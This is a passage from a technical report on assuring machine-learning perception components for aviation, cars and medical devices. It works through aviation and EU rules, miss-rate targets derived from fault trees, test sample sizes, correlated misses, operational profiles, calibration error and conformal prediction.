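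ISO/PAS 8800 also adds a safety life cycle for the AI element, with guidance on safety requirements, data sets, the assurance argument and measures during operation. An engineer who traces the missed pedestrian to a shortage of night images can therefore correct the data and document the change within that life cycle. ISO 21448 has the concept of a performance insufficiency, but it gives much less detail on how data and training produce one.

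### What EASA asks of an applicant

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that this term covers all the planned actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must then satisfy its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and have sufficient generalisation and robustness. Developers therefore have to correct errors in the process, such as wrong labels or a test set that overlaps with the training data, but the finished component may still give some wrong answers as long as it reaches the specified level.

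The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, has applicants start with the requirements, including safety requirements for performance and reliability, and requirements for monitoring the component, detecting unfamiliar inputs and recording data in operation. Applicants also define the component's operational design domain, which may be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system operates. EASA gives the example of stricter weather limits.

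Developers can legitimately deal with an error found in testing by excluding the conditions in which it occurs from the component's domain. If a sign detector performs badly in heavy rain, for example, they can exclude heavy rain. The aircraft must then be able to recognise heavy rain and manage without the detector. Otherwise the exclusion improves the performance figures, but the detector still misses the same signs in use.

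EASA expects three independent data sets, one each for training, validation and testing, although it may relax the independence requirement for less critical applications. Applicants choose suitable performance metrics and measure the model on data that reflect operational conditions. They must also provide quantifiable generalisation bounds, which are limits on the gap in performance between development and use. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the evidence usually combines extensive testing with theoretical analysis to show that "the model will not fail under new inputs".

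That wording is too strong. A bound can limit how often a model will fail, but it cannot exclude failure, and it holds only while new inputs come from the distribution for which it was derived. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. They call a check that inputs fit the right distribution an essential prerequisite for any guarantee on unseen data. They also recommend that developers study the model's failures on the test set and pass them to the safety assessment. A record of known errors can help analysts decide which errors the rest of the aircraft has to catch.

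Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude learned components at the two highest assurance levels. At the other levels, it will accept only components trained by supervised learning before they enter service. Developers cannot claim a lower level just because the learned component is a small part of a larger system.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses learned components case by case. An early example is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted test results to show that the network met its requirements. Collins and the FAA chose a low-criticality function, in which the pilot stays in charge and a poor recommendation should do little damage. The tolerable error rate would be much lower if the network controlled the aircraft's altitude directly.

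EASA's requirements and its interest in the component continue after approval. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests asking whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how that evidence is linked to the safety assessment.

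### The aviation rules in late 2026

EASA published its first formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and responses to them were still pending on 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA intends a second proposal to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second proposal was planned for 2026, but it had not appeared by that September.

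The agency also issued a draft third version of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). A reference for correct behaviour can be hard to find in these areas, as the collision-avoidance example of Smith and colleagues showed.

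A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International (group G-34) and EUROCAE (working group WG-114), is writing a companion industry standard for developing and assuring aeronautical products that use machine learning. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information is due in June 2027.

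Applicants in late 2026 therefore have detailed guidance but neither a finished industry standard nor final EASA rules. Until those exist, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects based on its concept papers. Each applicant has to agree with the regulator on what counts as a sufficient generalisation bound, and the answer could differ between projects.

### Expected accuracy in the EU AI Act

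EASA presents its November 2025 proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. For aircraft and cars, the Act amends the sector laws so that future rules will take these requirements into account, rather than imposing them directly. The requirements do apply directly to some other systems, such as a learned safety component in a gas supply network.

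Article 13 requires a provider, the company that places the system on the market, to give instructions to the organisations that use it. The instructions must state the level of accuracy against which the provider has tested and validated the system and "which can be expected". They must also describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect this level. For a gas leak detector, these might include high wind, which disperses the gas before it reaches the sensors.

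This is close to the idea of expected performance in Smith and colleagues' proposal, since it links what users can expect to what the provider tested. But the level "against which" a provider has tested a system could be the target or the result. Suppose the leak detector's target is to find 98 percent of leaks, and it finds 99.5 percent in tests. The provider could declare either figure. Article 9, on risk management, gives some support for declaring the target, because it requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. However, the phrase "can be expected" fits the measured result at least as well. The most useful instructions would give both figures and describe the test.

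Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Because the accuracy must be appropriate, a provider cannot satisfy the Act simply by publishing a poor figure honestly. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose, and neither article specifies a number.

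These duties did not yet apply in October 2026. The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in the gas network, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

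### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates learned components in medical devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale. A new image-analysis device may miss some tumours and still enter the market if evidence shows that it is as safe and effective as the earlier one.

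This comparison takes place before release, and the FDA has increasingly turned its attention to performance after release. In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, it described plans for monitoring performance in use as one way to control risk. In September 2025, it asked for public comments in a notice titled *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. The notice explains that performance can change with clinical practice, patient populations and input data. According to the FDA, tests on past data can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as those conditions change.

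In a notice issued for discussion, the FDA asked which metrics and data sources developers and hospitals use, and what should prompt them to investigate a decline in performance. The notice was not guidance, so it created no new duty to measure performance after release. The agency thus recognised that a baseline can go out of date, but did not settle who should check it or how.

### Requirements, tested figures and acceptable risk

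These frameworks all make use of test results, but they compare them with different things.

| Framework | Main reference | Use of the tested figure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Acceptable risk from each hazard | Helps to estimate the risk |
| EASA guidance | Requirements for the component | Shows whether the component meets them and should generalise |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Declared accuracy, which must also be appropriate | Tells users what to expect |
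| FDA review by equivalence | A device already on the market | Supports the comparison before release |

These standards and laws have different consequences when a component's performance declines. The earlier pedestrian detector, which fell from 99.5 percent in validation to 98.5 percent in service, would still meet a 98 percent requirement of the kind EASA expects, though monitoring should reveal the change. Under ISO 21448, engineers would have to determine whether the risk is still acceptable with three times as many misses. If a law like Article 13 applied and the instructions declared 99.5 percent, users would be relying on an outdated figure. If the instructions declared 98 percent, the figure would still be correct, but users would have no sign of the decline.

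A component can also be unacceptable even when it is exactly as accurate as declared. If the instructions for the gas leak detector state that it misses two leaks in a hundred, the network's operator can schedule manual inspections or install a second kind of sensor. But the people who live above the pipes never receive the instructions, and their risk falls only if the operator takes such measures.

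Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and then to take measures against the risks they cannot eliminate. They must also give users information. The remaining risk must be acceptable, so a provider cannot meet the requirement by declaring an error rate and leaving the risk unchanged.

The declared rate also doesn't show which errors occur. One leak detector might miss mostly small leaks that disperse harmlessly in the open air, while another misses large ones beneath buildings. The manufacturers could truthfully declare that both detectors find 98 percent of leaks, but an operator would need to know which leaks each one misses before relying on either.

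## Setting and testing a performance target before deployment

An analyst can judge an error rate only against a limit, and for a safety function that limit has to come from the harm that errors could cause. For the runway sign detector, Pai starts with the rate of faulty alerts that aviation guidance tolerates and derives from it the share of camera images in which the network may miss a sign.

### Failure probability in a deterministic model

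Because the network's answer to any given image is fixed, its failure probability depends on how often the images it gets wrong turn up. Suppose it misses every sign lit by low sun and finds all the others. If 4 percent of the sign images that reach it show low sun, its failure probability is 0.04. At an airport where 8 percent of them do, the same network has a failure probability of 0.08.Machine learning researchers have another name for this quantity. The generalization error of a model is its average loss over the true distribution of inputs x and correct answers y:

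R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer, ℓ is the loss and E is the average. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1, so under this loss the generalization error is the failure probability. Pai proves this for models that choose between two answers.

The result lets a safety analyst give machine learning engineers a limit on a quantity they already try to estimate. But the result depends on the choice of loss. Engineers usually train networks on smoother losses that also depend on the model's confidence, and a low value of such a loss does not directly give a failure probability.

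### From a faulty alert to a miss rate per image

A malfunction of the runway alert counts as minor because pilots also watch for signs. US Federal Aviation Administration guidance allows a minor failure condition an average probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), the source of most of Pai's figures, uses a fault tree to divide this allowance among the possible causes. The learned component is allowed to miss a sign on 4 flights in 10,000. An aircraft passes two "No Entry" signs on an average flight, so Pai works with a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

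The component has to decide from twelve images because the aircraft is moving. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 20 metres more while braking. Detection has to work from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. Pai quotes the speed, reaction time and distances without repeating their derivation. Twelve images in 1.2 seconds implies that the network processes about ten images a second.

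The component confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, so it misses the sign if the network misses seven or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and misses are independent of each other, the binomial distribution gives the probability of missing the sign:

Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(12 − m), summed over m = 7 to 12

C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of twelve. Pai reads his solution off a graph and does not state the result for each miss rate. The values below come from putting different rates into the formula.

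| Miss rate per image | Missed signs in 100,000 taxi operations | Relative to the limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 1/4 |
| 0.124 | 20 | At the limit |
| 0.15 | 67 | 3.4 times |
| 0.20 | 390 | 20 times |

Pai requires the network's miss rate to be at most 0.1, below the maximum of 0.124. This margin is smaller than it looks in one respect, because if the network missed twice as many images as allowed, the component would miss nearly eighty times as many signs.

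The choice of formula also affects the result. According to Pai, the 2024 study used the Poisson distribution, a common approximation to the binomial, and arrived at a miss rate of up to 0.19 with only five detections needed to confirm a sign. Under the binomial formula, this combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice Pai's limit.

Pai's requirement that the tolerable share of missed images in a sequence be 0.187 is harder to interpret. He calculates this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average number of misses and dividing by twelve. It cannot sensibly be a limit on every sequence. Three misses in twelve images would exceed it, but a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 and independent misses would produce three or more in about 11 percent of sequences, and the component would still confirm the sign in nearly all of them.

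All of Pai's requirements concern taxi operations in which a sign is present. A network that marked every image as showing a sign would meet all the numerical limits, and the crew would soon learn to ignore its alerts. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false detections, which he leaves to future work.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, study car detectors that use lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Their target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector passes on to the software that plans the car's path. A detector could meet this target by passing on almost nothing, so whenever they find that a detector meets the target, they also report the share of correct detections it kept.

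### From the test set to the true miss rate

The limit of 0.124 applies to the miss rate in actual use, which nobody can observe before release. Engineers can count the misses on a test set and work out how far the true rate is likely to be from that count. Pai does this with Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed bounds. For n independent test images, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most δ = 2e^(−2nε²). Solving for n gives the number of images needed:

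n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula then gives 26,393 images. If the network misses one in ten of them, the engineers can be at least 99.9 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000, half the limit.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of images, but it requires a large sample. Pai suggests that a normal approximation to the binomial could reduce the sample size. For a miss rate near 0.1, the approximation would require about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of images required under either method.

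Pai chose 0.001 for δ because it is proportional to the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This is a weak reason, because δ is the chance that engineers draw the wrong conclusion from the test set, while the safety objective concerns the chance of an event in operation, and the two need not be similar. A team could reasonably choose a larger or smaller δ depending on how much other evidence it has.

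Pai also proposes to use the formula to set the size of the training set, where it would bound the generalization gap. This use is doubtful because the learning algorithm chose the model for doing well on the training images, so the model's errors on them are not a fair sample of its errors elsewhere. The standard bound for training data grows with the number of models the algorithm could have chosen, and Pai's formula has no term for that number. The formula is sound for test images that played no part in training or in the choice of model.

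### Twelve images of the same sign

The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one image does not change the chance of a miss in the next. But all twelve images show the same sign in the same light, taken in just over a second. If the network always either missed all twelve or detected all twelve, the probability of missing the sign would be 0.1, which is 500 times the limit, although the network would still meet the requirement of one miss in ten images.

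Real detectors presumably fall between full independence and this extreme, but even a little clustering would be enough to put the component over its limit. If low sun spoils at least seven of the twelve images on more than 2 approaches in 10,000, the component exceeds the limit even if it finds every other sign.

Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, call it unrealistic to assume that misses are independent when a complex detector updates frequently. They describe a car in the KITTI driving data set that a lidar detector found for some time, lost for three time steps and then found again. The detector probably missed it because the car was far away and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker that assumed independent misses with probability 0.05 would have lowered the estimated probability that the car was still there from 99.9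 percent to about 11 percent. If the tracker had allowed misses to persist, the estimate would have been 87.5 percent. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tried. This is good evidence that misses cluster in road data, but it doesn't show how strongly they would cluster on a taxiway.

When a hazard requires a long run of misses, assuming that the misses are independent can give absurdly low probabilities. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If each image had an independent miss probability of 0.1, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 1 in 100 trillion. This figure is not credible, because the detector may never have learned to recognise this type of vehicle and would then tend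 to miss it in every image.

*The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated cars, assumes independence more cautiously. It bounds the rate of each dangerous sequence of errors separately for each condition, using a formula specific to that condition to relate errors in single images to the sequence. For example, it treats a series of errors in an object's position caused by interference from rain or snow as independent within that condition. This is plausible because falling drops are in different places in each image, but it would be much less plausible for low sun.

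### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and do not meet the binomial model's condition, but he says he uses the model only to set requirements. To verify the component, engineers must test it with realistic, dependent data against all ten requirements, including the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000.

This reply is enough to protect the safety claim, because a component that has passed a proper test against the original limit meets that limit, however its misses are distributed. But the reply does not justify the figure of 0.1. A network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, meets the per-image requirement but fails the per-sign requirement by a wide margin. A network that misses every third image has a miss rate of 0.33 and fails the per-image requirement, yet the component would confirm every sign, because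 it would still receive eight detections in every sequence.

Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the ideal, in which the network is always right, and the worst case, in which it is always wrong. He concludes that requirements based on random behaviour are the minimum the component needs. But the network that fails completely on one sign in ten is worse for this purpose than a random one with the same average miss rate, because its errors are systematic, as Pai says a fixed network's errors are.

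The per-image requirement is therefore best treated as a design target that helps engineers choose a network and a confirmation rule before they have a complete component to test. A network usually succeeds or fails on neighbouring images together, so one whose failure rate is well above the target is unlikely to be good enough. A network that meets the target may still be unsafe, and only tests on whole image sequences can determine whether it is.

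### Testing whole taxi operations

In a direct test, the complete component approaches a sign many times, and engineers count the approaches on which it fails to confirm the sign. Suppose it never fails. If the true probability of a missed sign is q, the chance of n independent successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. To support the limit with 95 percent confidence, engineers need enough approaches that a component exactly at the limit would have at most a 5 percent chance of such a perfect record:

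(1 − 0.0002)^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 14,978, a figure that Pai doesn't calculate. The test doesn't assume anything about how misses cluster within a sequence, because each approach counts once.

A test that allows no misses in 14,978 approaches is also hard to pass. A component that misses 5 signs in 100,000, as the binomial formula predicts for a miss rate of 0.1, has a quarter of the misses the limit allows. It would still have a 53 percent chance of missing at least one sign in the test. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one miss, it needs about 23,700 approaches for the same confidence. If the team retrains the model after a failed test, it has to restart the count with fresh data, because the engineers may have adjusted the new model to the approaches the old one failed on.

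Images from the same approach are not independent, so taking twelve images from each of about 2,200 approaches would not give Pai the 26,393 independent images his test needs. If each approach contributes one independent image, his test needs 26,393 approaches, compared with about 34,500 for the direct test at the same 99.9 percent confidence. The two tests are then similar in size, and the direct test measures the quantity that the safety objective concerns.

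Approaches may also depend on each other. A thousand approaches to the same sign on one sunny afternoon are poor evidence about other signs in fog. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with a runway detector for landing aircraft. The detector's developers found images of the same runway too similar to divide at random between training and validation, so they assigned all images of each runway to one set or the other.

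Patel and Jung found this shortage of independent data in two widely used driving data sets, KITTI and nuScenes. They argue that frames from one continuous recording depend on each other, so the number of recordings should be counted instead. By that count, neither data set was large enough to show that the detector met any of their target limits. The same data did produce some definite verdicts when they treated frames as independent. A team that counts frames can therefore be confident in a result that its recordings do not support.

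The direct test is feasible for the runway alert partly because a missed alert is only a minor failure. If the limit were a thousand times stricter, engineers would need about 15 million approaches without a miss. Simulation could supply many of them, but the engineers would also have to show that the detector misses signs about as often in simulated images as in real ones.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

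*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) estimates how often a trained classifier will be wrong in use. Its measure, the probability of misclassification per random input, is the same quantity as Pai's failure probability. Calculating it requires the operational profile, which describes how probable each input is in actual use. Software engineers have long used such profiles to plan tests.

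The overall miss rate depends on the profile. Suppose the sign detector misses the sign in 5 percent of images taken in dry weather and 40 percent of those taken in rain. At an airport where 10 percent of images are taken in rain, the overall miss rate is 0.085, which meets Pai's requirement. At an airport where 30 percent are taken in rain, the rate is 0.155, above his maximum. A test set with equal numbers of wet and dry images would give 0.225, which is wrong for both airports.

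In the first of the method's four steps, Dong and colleagues divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. They rely on an earlier finding that, in common image data sets, examples with different correct labels are at least a certain distance apart. If the cells are smaller than that distance, all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.

Next they estimate the probability that an input will fall into each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which spreads a little probability around every collected example and adds up the results. In the third step, they draw random inputs from each cell and count how often the classifier gives a wrong label. Finally they combine the cells:

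λ = Σ Op_i · λ_i

Op_i is the probability of cell i in operation, λ_i is the error rate within that cell, and λ is the overall probability of misclassification. Combining the uncertainty of the separate estimates gives an upper bound on λ.

They demonstrated the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, because points of different classes were at least 0.004013 apart. The estimated probability of misclassification was 0.0049 when each cell's error rate was weighted by the probability of an input falling in that cell, compared with an unweighted average of 0.0030. The weighted figure was higher because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also most common.

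The error rate on ordinary test data was 0.018, almost four times the estimate. On a sparser artificial data set, the test error was 0.080 and the estimate 0.0083. Dong and colleagues take these low estimates as a sign that the classifiers are robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error estimates the same probability, and a nearly tenfold difference should worry an analyst.

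Part of the explanation may be how the method labels empty cells, which contain no collected data. It assigns each one the label that the classifier predicts most often there. If the classifier is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records no errors in it. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption when a classifier performs very poorly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs from those regions.

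Their upper bounds also need checking. For the first example, they report a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 percent upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, which gives about 0.0088. The published bound matches the mean plus 1.96 times the variance itself, so it is much too low unless the column labelled as variance contains the standard deviation.

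### From points in a square to an underwater vehicle

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, so the space of possible images has too many cells for any computer to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers that preserve its main features. They estimate the operational profile in this smaller space, choose a limited number of examples at random, and test the classifier on slightly altered versions of each. The overall estimate is a weighted average over these examples.

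The results can differ greatly from ordinary test errors. A classifier of handwritten digits had a test error of 2.4 percent and an estimated misclassification probability of 0.05 percent. A classifier of small photographs had a test error of 8.5 percent and an estimate of 32 percent. Dong and colleagues then retrained the photograph classifier on images altered to make it misclassify them, a technique called adversarial training. The estimate fell to 10 percent but the test error rose to 16 percent, so which version a safety analyst would prefer depends on the measure used.

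The choice between the estimate and the ordinary test error depends on which inputs will arrive in service. The estimate includes many artificially altered images, and Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. The ordinary test error may be the better guide if real cameras rarely produce such alterations, but the estimate deserves more weight if sensor noise is common.

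Dong and colleagues also apply the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. Its camera and detection network must recognise six kinds of object, including an oil barrel and the cage in which the vehicle docks. A hazard analysis and a fault tree show how a misclassified object can lead to wrong navigation and then to the loss of a safe distance from the equipment. In principle, engineers could use the tree to derive a target for the network, much as Pai does.

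Dong and colleagues suggest basing the target for the whole vehicle on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such data may be lacking. Their case study therefore gives estimates for the network but no number to compare them with. They plot how these estimates change with the number of examples sampled, and conclude that adversarial training made the network more robust. In a further study, on a real ground vehicle that recognises traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced a standard score for detection accuracy from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. They warn that a loss of this size can make a network less reliable overall.

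The method rests on seven stated assumptions, including correct cell sizes, a classifier that does better than random guessing in every cell, and independence between the estimates for different cells. Dong and colleagues admit that this independence is hard to justify in practice. They also assume that successive inputs are independent. Their method's estimate of the miss rate per image could be compared with Pai's 0.124, but it would not measure how often seven misses occur in the same sequence of twelve.

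The most important assumption behind a performance target is probably that the collected data represent operational use. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced training data, with similar numbers of examples in each category, so that the model performs well on all of them. The frequencies in such a data set are a poor guide to how often each category occurs in operation. Dong and colleagues propose reweighting the examples using expert knowledge or records from similar products, or estimating the operational profile from data collected in operation. The images need no labels for this purpose, because the profile describes only how often inputs occur. An airline could film taxiways for a year before installing a detector and use the recordings to recalculate the expected miss rate for its own airports.

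## Calibration and the prediction of error for each output

A miss rate is a single figure for a whole stream of images, even when an airline has recalculated it for its own airports. It gives an analyst no reason to trust one detection more than another, although a sign 20 metres away in clear light is surely easier to recognise than one 85 metres away in drizzle. Many models attach a confidence to each answer, and engineers can use development data to check how well that confidence matches the model's accuracy. They can also replace the answer with a set of possible answers, or train a second model to predict the first model's error. All these methods use the component's performance on other inputs to assess one output, so they depend on the baseline as much as the miss rate does.

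### Confidence and the share of correct answers

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by this condition:

Pr(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct answer and P̂ is the model's confidence. If the model is calibrated, then, for example, 80 percent of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

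No finite test can check this for every value of p, because a test set may contain only one answer with a confidence of 0.8137. Engineers therefore sort the test outputs into bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, summed over all bins m

|B_m| is the number of outputs in bin m and n is the number in all bins together. The share of correct answers in the bin is acc(B_m), and their average confidence is conf(B_m).

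Suppose 1,000 of a sign detector's 10,000 test outputs have a confidence of 0.9, and 820 of them are right. The accuracy in this bin is 0.82, which is 0.08 below the confidence. The bin holds a tenth of the outputs, so it adds 0.008 to the ECE. If confidence and accuracy matched in every other bin, the ECE would be 0.008, even though answers at 0.9 are wrong almost twice as often as their confidence implies. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest minimising the largest difference between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.08 here.

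From this record, an analyst can estimate that the probability that the next output with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong is about 0.18, provided the input comes from the same stream as the test images.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that most of the networks they tested had an ECE between 4 and 10 percent, and that large modern networks tended to be overconfident. They suspected that training caused the overconfidence, because once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the algorithm can still reduce the loss by making the network more confident.

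Their preferred remedy, temperature scaling, uses a single number. A network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z by the same positive number T before the conversion:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all answers j

The result q_k is the new probability of answer k. A temperature T above 1 makes the network less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. Engineers choose the T that makes the correct answers in a held-out data set most probable, without changing the network.

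For a detector with two possible answers, a temperature of 1.45 would turn a confidence of 0.9 into 0.82, which would correct the bin in the example. It would also turn 0.99 into 0.96 and 0.6 into 0.57, whether or not those figures needed correcting. Despite this crudeness, the method reduced the ECE from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories.

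Temperature scaling never changes which answer has the highest probability, so the model's error rate stays the same, but the wider system may behave differently. For example, if a braking controller accepts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.85, it will reject a detection whose confidence scaling has lowered from 0.9 to 0.82. Engineers who recalibrate a component have to revise any thresholds that depend on its confidence and retest the component.

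### Well-calibrated detectors that miss objects

A detector that recognises the sign in half of the images that show one, and always reports a confidence of 0.5, would be perfectly calibrated on these images, because all its outputs fall into one bin where accuracy equals confidence. If its misses were independent, the twelve-image rule from Pai's example would fail to confirm about 39 percent of signs, compared with a limit of 0.02 percent. The confidence would not help to identify the bad detections either, because it never varies.

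Even when confidence varies between outputs, it is useful only if the system can respond to a low value, for instance by handing control to the crew, and low values are rare enough to make that practical.

An object detector's ECE also leaves out any pedestrian the detector misses, because the detector attaches a confidence only to the boxes it draws around the objects it finds. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on road scenes from clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They measured detection accuracy with mean average precision, a score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right.

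| Detector | ECE on clear days | ECE at night | Fall in detection accuracy at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.016 | 0.014 | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.014 | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.014 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.202 | 0.256 | 50% |
| DETR | 0.438 | 0.579 | 63% |

The three YOLO detectors were slightly better calibrated at night, although their detection accuracy fell by more than half. This may be because they missed more objects but the boxes they did draw were about as reliable. About 75 percent of the boxes that YOLO11m drew around people were correct on clear days and 74 percent at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55 to 36 percent. The ECE can also be low because it weights each confidence range by the number of boxes in it. If 95 percent of a detector's boxes are wrong and have a confidence near zero, they add almost nothing to the ECE, and the other 5 percent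 could be overconfident by 0.2 and add only 0.01.

Mahin and colleagues took the clear and the night images from different data sets, so differences in cameras and places may explain part of the change. Even so, a team that checked these YOLO detectors only with the ECE would have had no warning that they were missing many more people.

### Conformal prediction with 999 calibration scores

Conformal prediction comes with a theorem about how often its sets contain the correct answer. Suppose a car's camera reads speed-limit signs, and the developers have kept 999 labelled images out of training. They will accept sets that omit the correct limit 10 percent of the time.

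For each held-back image, they calculate a score, which in a simple version of the method is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct limit. If the model gave it a probability of 0.7, the score is 0.3. They sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and find the position of the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.9⌉ = 900

Here n is the number of scores, α is the error allowance, and the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is therefore the 900th smallest score.

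If that score is 0.85, the set for a new sign contains every speed limit with a model probability of at least 0.15. For one sign, the model might give probabilities of 0.70 for 50 km/h, 0.20 for 80 km/h and 0.10 for 30 km/h. The set then contains 50 and 80 km/h, and the car can obey the lower limit.

The guarantee follows from counting. Together with the new sign's own score, there are 1,000 scores. If the new sign is like the held-back ones, its score is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. It has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct limit:

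Pr(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

C(X) is the set for input X. The argument does not require a good model, since a poor one simply produces larger sets.

The argument requires the held-back examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from one distribution, but generally fails when the held-back images were collected in summer and the new one was taken in winter.

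The probability in the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, and they have only one. *Inductive Conformal Prediction for Guaranteed Class-Label Coverage in Object Detection* states that the true coverage for a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution or tends to be higher than that distribution gives. With 999 scores and an allowance of 10 percent, this distribution has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of just under 0.01. With 99 scores, the standard deviation is about 0.03, and a component calibrated for 90 percent could easily have a true coverage of 87 percent.

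Stricter targets need more data. For an allowance of 2 in 10,000, Pai's limit for missed signs, the formula requires at least 4,999 scores, each from a separate approach to a sign. With fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to contain every possible answer. With exactly 4,999, the threshold is the largest score, so the worst approach in the data determines it.

The method is also less informative when there are few possible answers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes how a classifier with two possible answers could meet a 90 percent target by returning both answers for 90 percent of inputs and a single wrong answer for the rest. A runway sign detector that did this would satisfy the theorem but never give a useful answer.

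### Average coverage and particular situations

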